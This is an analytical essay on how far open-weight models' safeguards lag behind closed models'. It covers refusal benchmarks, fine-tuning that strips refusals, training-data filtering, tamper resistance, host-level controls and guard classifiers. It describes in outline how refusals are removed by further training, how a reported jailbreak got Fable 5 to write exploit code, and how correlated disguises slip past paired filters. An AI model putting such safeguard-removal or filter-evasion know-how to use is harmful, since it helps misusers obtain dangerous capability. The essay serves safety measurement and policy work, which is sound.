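To find out whether open-weight models are catching up, testers need to test models from different dates with the same questions, attacks and graders, and retest the old models when they add new attacks. Otherwise, the new attacks can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose an open-weight model from 2025 refused 80% of harmful requests under the jailbreaks known that year, and its successor refused 70% under those known in 2026. If the older model refuses only 50% under the 2026 jailbreaks, the successor is 20 percentage points better.

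Closed models are harder to retest than open-weight models because developers withdraw old versions and change their filters, so testers would have to run the closed models every few months and keep the results.

No existing benchmark meets all these conditions.

| Benchmark | Models | Jailbreaks | Main obstacle to a time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench questions in HELM Safety | 81 | No | Scores are near the maximum |
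| FORTRESS | 26 | Yes | Developers can train on the public prompts |
| Cisco's conversation tests | 8, all open-weight | Yes | No closed models |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 4, all closed | Yes | No open-weight models |
| BioTIER | 52 | No | Covers only direct questions |
| Gray Swan's misuse tests | 54 | Yes | Public only since December 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | 56 | Yes | First published in December 2026 |
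| Arena's agent tests | 15, all open-weight | No | No closed models yet |

HELM Safety has the longest record. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes 81 models' answers to the same 400 harmful requests in its version of *HarmBench*, and does the same for the 450 prompts in *XSTest*, which test for needless refusals. The lab marks both as saturated, and its HarmBench requests are direct, without the original's 16 attack methods. Gray Swan's tests look more promising because they cover many models, include jailbreaks and use private questions that developers cannot train on.

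Item response theory, the method behind CAISI's capability scale, could help to join older and newer tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to six safety benchmarks with up to 82 models, using this standard formula:

Probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of safety, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. If tests from two years share some questions, testers can use those questions to place models from both years on one scale, even if the other questions differ. The study fits each benchmark separately, so it produces six scales and not yet a single index of safety. A single index would depend on the assumption that a model that is safer in one respect tends to be safer in others, and GLM-5.2's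 mixed results cast doubt on that.

### A rough safeguard lag for biology

The models BioTIER covers came out over several years. Although SecureBio did not publish it as a time series, one can choose a refusal rate as the standard and look for the earliest tested model of each kind to meet it.

| Dangerous biology questions refused | Earliest closed model | Earliest open-weight model | Safeguard lag |
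|---|---|---|---|
| At least 45% | o1 (December 2024) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 8 months |
| At least 60% | o1 (December 2024) | Beam (November 2026) | 23 months |
| At least 90% | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | None by November 2026 | At least 18 months |

All three lags are longer than Epoch AI's four-month estimate for general capability, but they are rough. SecureBio tested the closed models in 2026, and the models' developers may have added filters after release. If o1 refused fewer questions in December 2024 than in SecureBio's test, the first two lags are overestimates. All three could also be too low, because closed models that SecureBio did not test could have met the standards earlier. The 23-month figure also depends on Reflection's test of its own model.

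These dates mark the first open-weight model to meet each standard, but later models did not keep to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 are newer and more capable than gpt-oss-120b, but each refused less than 35% of the questions. If every new open-weight model at the leading edge of capability has to meet the standard, open-weight models had not reached 45% by the summer of 2026.

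## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

A benchmark that only sends prompts tests an open-weight model as its developer released it. Someone planning to misuse the model can also alter its weights, and will use whichever version helps more. The benchmark result is therefore a lower bound on the help a misuser can get. Researchers can find out how much more help is available by altering the weights and testing again.

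As released, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that after OpenAI trained the model further, it answered the questions and scored above the human expert baseline.

A model can score low on a dangerous task because it refuses to help or because it lacks the ability. The difference matters little while the weights stay unchanged, but further training removes refusals far more easily than it adds missing abilities.

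### Willingness and knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the two separately. The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, multiplied them to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give:

Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly

The safety gap is the increase in this figure after someone removes the model's safeguards. The team used an AI model to write 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To measure knowledge, the team used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. The team counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge.

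The main results are for biology and cover Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. As released, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-weight model complied much more often. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed their knowledge scores, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

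Applying 5% and 95% compliance to both of those models gives a rough idea of the gap:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.03 | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.04 |
| Without safeguards | 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 | 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The gap grows with model size because larger models contain more knowledge, while refusals keep the measured dangerous capability of most released models close to zero. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. A benchmark that tests only released models could therefore produce the same low score every year while the capability that refusals hide rises.

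The multiplication probably understates this growth, because a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Correcting for guesses lowers the scores from 55% and 85% to 40% and 80%, so the largest model can answer about twice as many questions as the smallest without guessing, rather than about one and a half times as many. However, models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on related subjects, in which case all the figures are too high.

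Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One of the team's two methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other method had little effect on quality, so someone can remove the safeguards without making the model much worse. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that companies can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

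The study covers only two model families, both from 2024, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Anthropic's more recent test of GLM-5.3 with altered weights suggests the basic finding still holds for much stronger models.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Removing a model's refusals gives access to its existing capabilities, but a well-funded attacker could also train it to be more capable. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues simulated such an attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber operations. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero.

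They compared the results with those from a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and from the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| o3 | SecureBio's biology tests | About equal on average |
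| o3 | Cyber tests | Worse overall |
| Three open-weight models | OpenAI's biology tests | Usually the best, but often by little or nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web access | SecureBio's biology tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Human experts | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse |

OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

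The other open-weight models did not get the same extra training, so the study underestimates what an attacker could do with them. If they had, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller. That supports OpenAI's claim that its release added little risk, but it also means the risk from open weights as a whole was higher than the study measured. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, although SecureBio's part in the testing provides some check.

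The study's conclusion was relative to the models available in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models of the time struggled to complete complex cyber operations from start to finish. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one run out of ten. Being "no worse than existing open-weight models" is therefore a much weaker standard for a new release now than it was for gpt-oss.

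The result for gpt-oss itself may also be out of date, even though its weights have not changed. Attackers now have better training methods and stronger models to help them, so they might elicit more capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after harmful fine-tuning. The documentation for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have taken such measures without reporting them.

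### Removing hazardous material before training

If a model never learned about a dangerous subject, an attacker cannot recover that knowledge from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. This is the filtering research by UK AISI and its partners mentioned in the first section.

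The filter first looked for words on a list of hazardous terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest, including many harmless ones. In a milder version, they used a small classifier during the last stage of training to decide which of the flagged documents to keep. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

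The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one form of the biological-threat test. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, each an update of the weights after a batch of examples. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end of this, whereas the defences added after training had failed in less than a tenth as many steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

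These results are strong, but they come from small models. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many weights, and a larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering.

The tests also measured factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. The public version of the main test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

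The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it, and they did well on questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a second defence after training reduced this, but no defence or combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper gains less from the model. That is less reassuring for an AI agent that searches for papers itself, although an agent that knows nothing about a subject may search less well, as people do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

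The failed attempt at filtering on gpt-oss, mentioned earlier, is limited evidence against the method because it did not test removing nearly all of the biology data. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half and compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. Both did about equally well in biology, which shows that halving the data had little effect.

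### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best-documented attempt to remove hazardous material from a leading open-weight model concerns cyber operations. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in two later stages of training and removed it from both, while keeping general coding tasks.

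It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, a model had to get the target to run code of its choosing, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, all from Moonshot's own testing:

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
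| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If so, the model completed just two fewer with the cuts, which could easily be chance. The increase from 7 to 17 tasks between K3 and K3.1 Pro is much too large to be chance. If the test had 42 or 63 tasks, the evidence that the cuts worked would be somewhat stronger.

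The tasks were probably also easier than those in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of them, but it did not reach the same result in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. The score of 81% therefore does not show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with the best closed models.

The main effect of the cuts was to delay the capability slightly. Whether they also narrowed the safeguard lag depends on the standard. They could help meet a standard that limits how capable an open-weight model may be, even after someone alters it, but a model that solves 81% of the tasks is probably above any useful limit. They don't help meet a standard that requires a model to refuse exploit development.

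The cuts delayed Moonshot's own cyber progress in open weights by an estimated two to four weeks, if the difference was real at all. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 points over that time. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or one-sixth, which is about 17 days of progress at a steady pace. Percentages rise more slowly as they approach 100, so it may be fairer to use the logarithm of the odds of success, the scale behind CAISI's capability scores. On that scale, the cuts removed 27% of the gain, or 27 days.

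Such a delay can shorten the exposure period, but it does not change the safeguard lag. Even a shorter exposure period is doubtful in this case, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, already scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot described its aim in similar terms, saying it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). Maier adds that Moonshot placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a rule sets a minimum capability lag but no maximum capability, so it allows increasingly dangerous open-weight models as the frontier advances. Outsiders cannot check whether Moonshot followed it because the benchmark is internal.

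The cuts may be less durable than those in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it does not measure how much training an attacker would need to recover the missing ability.

Moonshot had reasons besides safety to make the cuts and publicise them. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. Even so, few developers have published a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard, and it would be useful if more did.

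### How long protections last

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove after a model has learned dangerous material. They have trained refusals meant to survive later changes to the model, and developed "unlearning" methods for making a model forget a subject. Evidence available in 2026 suggests these protections do not last long.

| Protection | How long it lasted | Who tested it |
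|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training and unlearning | Dozens of steps | Various researchers, reviewed by Casper and colleagues |
| Methods designed to resist tampering | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples | Often the methods' own developers |
| The best of those methods | Several hundred steps | Other researchers, reviewed by Casper and colleagues |
| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps | The team that built the filter |

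The second and third rows differ by less than they appear to, because 10,000 examples are only 625 steps at 16 examples per step, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Outside testers have broken defences that their developers considered strong, so the result for filtered data also needs outside confirmation. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so others can try to confirm it.

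Casper and colleagues found that defences that survive repeated fine-tuning usually make the model noticeably less knowledgeable or fluent, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

Work published in 2026 has not changed this assessment. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It was built because earlier studies had used such different attacks and measures that their results were hard to compare or reproduce. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports weaknesses in defences against fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, favours investing in built-in safeguards but describes them as early-stage and technically demanding.

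Steps are also a poor measure of protection because they give little indication of the time and money an attack takes. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than computing, but they consider it unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

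A standard based on cost would be more useful for measuring the safeguard lag. It could require, for example, that an outside team with $10,000 and a month of work cannot raise a model's dangerous capability above a stated level. GLM-5.3 would fail any such standard that counted its refusals as the protection, because Anthropic removed them for about $4,400 in computing. No leading open-weight model has publicly passed a test of this kind, so only a minimum for the lag is known so far (it is right-censored).

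## Safeguards that only the operator of a model can apply

System-level safeguards depend on an operator, which may be the developer or a company that hosts other developers' models. An operator can filter requests and answers, monitor use, ban accounts, check identities, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. When someone runs a copy on their own hardware, only that person can apply these measures to it.

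### Two versions of one model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and runs behind guard classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity classifiers turned off, and at first only a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists access with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers on.

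Anthropic tries to block ransomware and other mainly criminal work on Fable 5, and to allow routine defence such as debugging and installing security updates. It also blocks exploit development and similar dual-use work on Fable 5, but allows it on Mythos 5 for customers it has vetted.

Anthropic has published several figures on how well the filters work, most of them in its launch announcement. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds the result of a repair in June, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the effect of an update in August.

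| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Progress on offensive cyber tasks when testers did not try to evade the filters | None |
| Harmful single cyber requests answered, with or without 30 public jailbreaks | None |
| Universal jailbreaks found in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty | None |
| Sessions in which a filter triggered | Under 5% |
| Uses of a reported bypass that the repaired filter blocks | Over 99% |
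| Fall in biology requests passed to the weaker model after the August update | About 85% |

These results are good but not complete. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test before launch.

The figure of under 5% includes justified blocks as well as false alarms. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious and the filters trigger in 40. Even if they catch the malicious one, the other 39 triggers are false alarms, which is only 3.9% of harmless sessions but almost all of the triggers. The average also hides large differences between users, since Fable 5 at first blocked nearly all biology requests. The 85% fall in August suggests most of those blocks were on requests Anthropic now considers acceptable.

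### Monitoring and account bans

A filter checks one exchange at a time, but monitoring can find patterns across many, such as an attack split into harmless-looking questions and spread over several accounts. The operator needs stored records to do this. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through other companies' clouds.

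These methods work on any model. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) notes that a request limit works the same way on GPT-5.5 and on a modified open-weight model, and that a cluster of linked accounts looks the same whichever model the accounts use. It expects many of the tools that payment networks use, which keep card fraud to about 0.07% of the value of sales, to work for AI providers too. Payment networks can absorb losses of that size, but a single user whom an AI provider fails to detect could cause a catastrophe with biological weapons.

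Bans usually come after the operator has answered some requests, and they stop future use but cannot take back those answers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which the banned user was a safety researcher. Agarwal was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 and sent biology questions to OpenAI's models for comparison and grading. OpenAI revoked the account's key for prohibited biological use about two days after the first questions. Until then, it had not refused or cut short any answer on those grounds.

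Nothing replaces monitoring or bans once a model has been downloaded. A company can record what its staff ask its copy, but someone misusing a private copy will not report their own requests. The safeguard lag therefore has no end date for private copies. It can be measured for hosted copies, because a host starts keeping records and closing accounts on a particular day.

### Identity checks and access tiers

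An operator can also check users before giving them a more dangerous version of a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in an arrangement similar to Anthropic's, gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners.

Such checks are much easier to apply to a short list of organisations than to the public. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

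Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the nearest equivalent among leading open-weight models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai first gave the model to selected partners and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive cyber functions. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

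The restrictions on access did not last long. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and published the weights on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), or on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai can still vet users of its own service, but anyone it turns down can download the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

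Z.ai delayed A(open), the day the capability became available in open weights, by 11 to 14 days. This gave the partners time to find and repair flaws. The delay did not bring forward G(open), the day open-weight models meet a given standard, if that standard requires lasting control over access.

Developers can also require an identity check before download. Hugging Face lets them review each applicant by hand before releasing the files, and a demonstration page on the site, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, uses this feature to recreate Z.ai's application form for partners. But the check happens only once, the developer cannot withdraw approval later, and an approved applicant can pass the files to anyone. A gated release could meet a standard that requires the developer to know who has the weights, but only until someone makes an unauthorized copy.

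### Repair and withdrawal

The June export controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique, and on July 1 it restored access for all users with that filter in place. The new filter caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. The model had been offline since June 12, so the public could have used the bypass for three days at most.

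This shows how fast an operator can act, but the repair may not have prevented much harm. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

For open-weight models, the lag in repairing a jailbreak can be measured only in new releases, as the time from the jailbreak's discovery to the first release that resists it. This can be longer than one generation: a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro. Copies that people already have stay vulnerable unless their holders choose to update, which a misuser has no reason to do.

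Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 and allows a higher rating when no quick repair is possible, which is always true of a jailbreak that works on downloaded weights. The rating counts only what the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less serious once an open-weight model can do the same work, and repairing it then prevents less harm.

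The difference between closed and open-weight models is even clearer when a developer withdraws a model. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes companies' requests on to many models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), within four days of its launch Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, and nobody outside the company had a copy they could keep using.

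Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.3 in the same way. Its model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists 410,074 downloads in a month, though one user can account for many of these. It also lists 37 quantized versions, which other people have compressed to need less memory, and these would remain if the original page were deleted. Hugging Face (2026) reports that many developers without a company or university behind them compress, adapt and republish other developers' models, and that such developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Because a published model cannot be withdrawn however much time passes, "lag" has no useful meaning for this safeguard.

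### Whether hosting companies can take over these controls

UK AISI argues that publishing a model's weights permanently ends these controls, so the safeguard lag is infinite under any standard that requires them on every copy. The argument is correct, but an infinite lag is not much use as a measurement. It is the same for a developer that publishes weights without any precautions as for one that first works with security partners for months, and nothing that hosts do afterwards can shorten it.

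Few people can run the largest models themselves. KIberblick lists the full version of GLM-5.3 at 1,508 gigabytes. The most compressed version still needs 217 gigabytes and is noticeably worse. Most users would therefore depend on a host, which could apply the same controls as the developer of a closed model. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, describes hosting services as an often overlooked group that can reduce harm from open models.

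How much a host can do depends on what it rents out. The categories below are partly based on Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report*.

| Where the model runs | Who normally sees the requests | Controls available to someone other than the user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | All of them |
| A host that charges for each token | The host | All of them, on its own service |
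| Rented chips running the customer's software | The customer | Closing the account |
| The customer's own hardware | The customer | None |

Some gateways also pass requests to several hosts through one connection, so a user whom one host refuses can easily try another.

Much open-weight use goes through hosts. Vercel counted 29% of the tokens on its gateway in June 2026 as open-weight, up from 11% in April. The share had reached 62% by August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Constellation Research also relays the hosts' own figures. Together AI says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month.

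None of these figures gives the hosted share of all open-weight use, because nobody counts private use. Gateways leave out people who run models themselves, and each gateway covers a small part of the market. MIT Sloan reports that OpenRouter, another gateway, handles about 1% of global spending on running AI models.

Indirect evidence suggests that ordinary companies prefer hosts. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Those who used open models rarely complained about the quality of the models. They complained most about deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure, which a host would handle.

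The label "self-hosted" can also be misleading, because the model may run on a rented machine. According to The New Stack, Runpod, which rents out computing, ranked the most popular self-hosted models using the deployment logs of more than 500,000 developers. Runpod could see which models these developers were running on its machines. A company in this position could refuse to serve a particular model or check the identity of customers who want it. It would be harder for the company to judge how customers use the model, because it does not normally read their requests.

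Agarwal's audit directly compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the same model on Together AI, which ran the official weights without one.

| Prompts refused | Moonshot's service | Together AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's service answered only 2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 13.5% at Together AI, but it was nearly useless for the harmless ones. The filter probably caused most of the difference, because most of the harmless prompts got an empty answer instead of a written refusal. The comparison is inexact because Agarwal turned on the model's step-by-step reasoning at Moonshot but not at Together AI. An appendix also gives different percentages for what seems to be the same test, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

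The same weights can therefore come with a strict filter or with none, depending on the host. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) found systematic differences in moderation even between the web page and the API for what is supposedly the same model. A host could also attract customers by dropping a filter that blocks 70% of harmless prompts.

Privacy is another selling point that conflicts with control. DigitalOcean does not store the requests that customers send to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek on its platform. This protects confidential data but leaves DigitalOcean with no record to search for misuse across conversations. Anthropic, by contrast, required 30 days of storage.

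Hosts also increasingly run modified models. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' data. Such training can accidentally weaken refusals, which makes the host's controls more important.

Z.ai has tried to influence hosts through its licence for GLM-5.3. A company that sells access to the model, or lets customers fine-tune it, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement applies to the largest cloud companies but not to smaller hosts, which a misuser could use instead. According to noze, it also exempts services that only relay requests to other hosts. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion weights, has a standard MIT licence without the requirement, and it had nearly five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3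 by September 2.

The hardware a misuser would need to run GLM-5.3 is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a funded group. PulseAugur's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 model deployed on serverless GPUs* describes GLM-5.2 running on eight rented Nvidia H200 chips, and GLM-5.3 is about the same size. The cloud company Vultr has run GLM-5.3 on newer B200 chips, which it rents from $3.50 an hour each. At that price, eight would cost $28 an hour, or about $4,700 for a week of continuous use. A compressed version of 467 gigabytes would just fit on a desktop computer that KIberblick prices at a little over €10,000.

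KIberblick notes that a self-hosted model has no provider to block anything. It also argues that GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't apply to work that the commercial model's operator would block.

People who misuse models are also more likely than other users to choose private copies. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites an observation by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where moderation is rarely possible. That preference may be harder to act on with a model the size of GLM-5.3 than with an image generator, which can be small enough for a home computer.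 Still, if a large share of ordinary use went through hosts, that would not show that an equal share of misuse did.

Strict filters can push defenders towards private copies as well. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff used their own copy of GLM-5.2. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face still recommended that hosts keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a vetted private model ready for work that hosted models reject.

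**A lag for hosted copies.** The protection that hosts give depends on how many would-be misusers need them and how many of those they stop:

Share of would-be misusers who can still use the model = 1 − (share who depend on hosts × share of those whom hosts stop)

If 80% of misusers depend on hosts and the hosts stop 90% of those, 28% of all misusers can still use the model. That would be a large reduction, even though the safeguard lag for private copies is infinite. But if one host has no controls and accepts anyone, misusers can move there. If this lowers the share stopped by hosts from 90% to 20%, 84% of all misusers can still use the model.

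A safeguard standard for hosted open-weight models should therefore apply to the least strict host that the public can use. By that rule, Kimi K3 did not meet a misuse-filter standard in August 2026, because Together AI offered it without a filter. Hosts could still end this lag by agreeing on common rules, so it is right-censored rather than infinite. Those rules would mostly stop people who lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves, so expected harm would fall proportionally less than the number of misusers.

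## Open guard classifiers compared with proprietary filters

A host can filter an open-weight model by downloading a ready-made guard classifier from Meta, Google, Mistral or others. Anthropic does not release its filters. Both open and proprietary filters have release dates, so this is the one safeguard for which we can calculate an ordinary lag. That lag depends on the test used. Open guards do at least as well as commercial filters on plainly harmful requests, but none appears to have publicly withstood the kind of long attack by skilled people that Anthropic's filters have faced.

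### How a guard classifier works

Most guard classifiers are language models that give a verdict instead of a reply. With Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, the operator supplies an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to judge. The model calculates one score for "yes" and one for "no". Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

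Harm score = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

If the two scores are equal, the result is 0.5, the usual threshold for blocking. An operator who raises the threshold blocks fewer harmless texts but lets more harmful ones through.

The operator can check the request before the main model receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Checking answers is harder because chatbots display them while still writing them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which score the answer again after every token and stop it partway if the score gets too high. Language models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list might permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

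A filter can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of blocking harmless ones can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones will block about 100 harmless requests out of 10,000, and probably the harmful one, so about 99% of its blocks will be mistakes.

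Many benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does. They often report F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that were harmful. The filter in the example would have an F1 of about 97% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but about 2% on the traffic described.

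Using one filter for requests and another for answers reduces misses. If each filter misses 5% and their misses are unrelated, 0.25% of harmful exchanges get past both. In practice the misses are probably related, because a disguise that gets harmful text past one filter may also get it past the other. Together, the filters also wrongly flag almost 2% of harmless exchanges.

### Releases since 2023

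| Date | Filter | Weights | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama Guard (Meta) | Open | Pioneered the use of a fine-tuned language model to check requests and answers |
| 2024 | WildGuard (Allen AI) | Open | Also detects whether a model refused |
| July 2024 | ShieldGemma (Google) | Open | Scores text against a policy that the operator can change |
| January 2025 | Constitutional classifiers (Anthropic) | Closed | Can stop an answer partway |
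| October 2025 | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Open | Covers many languages |
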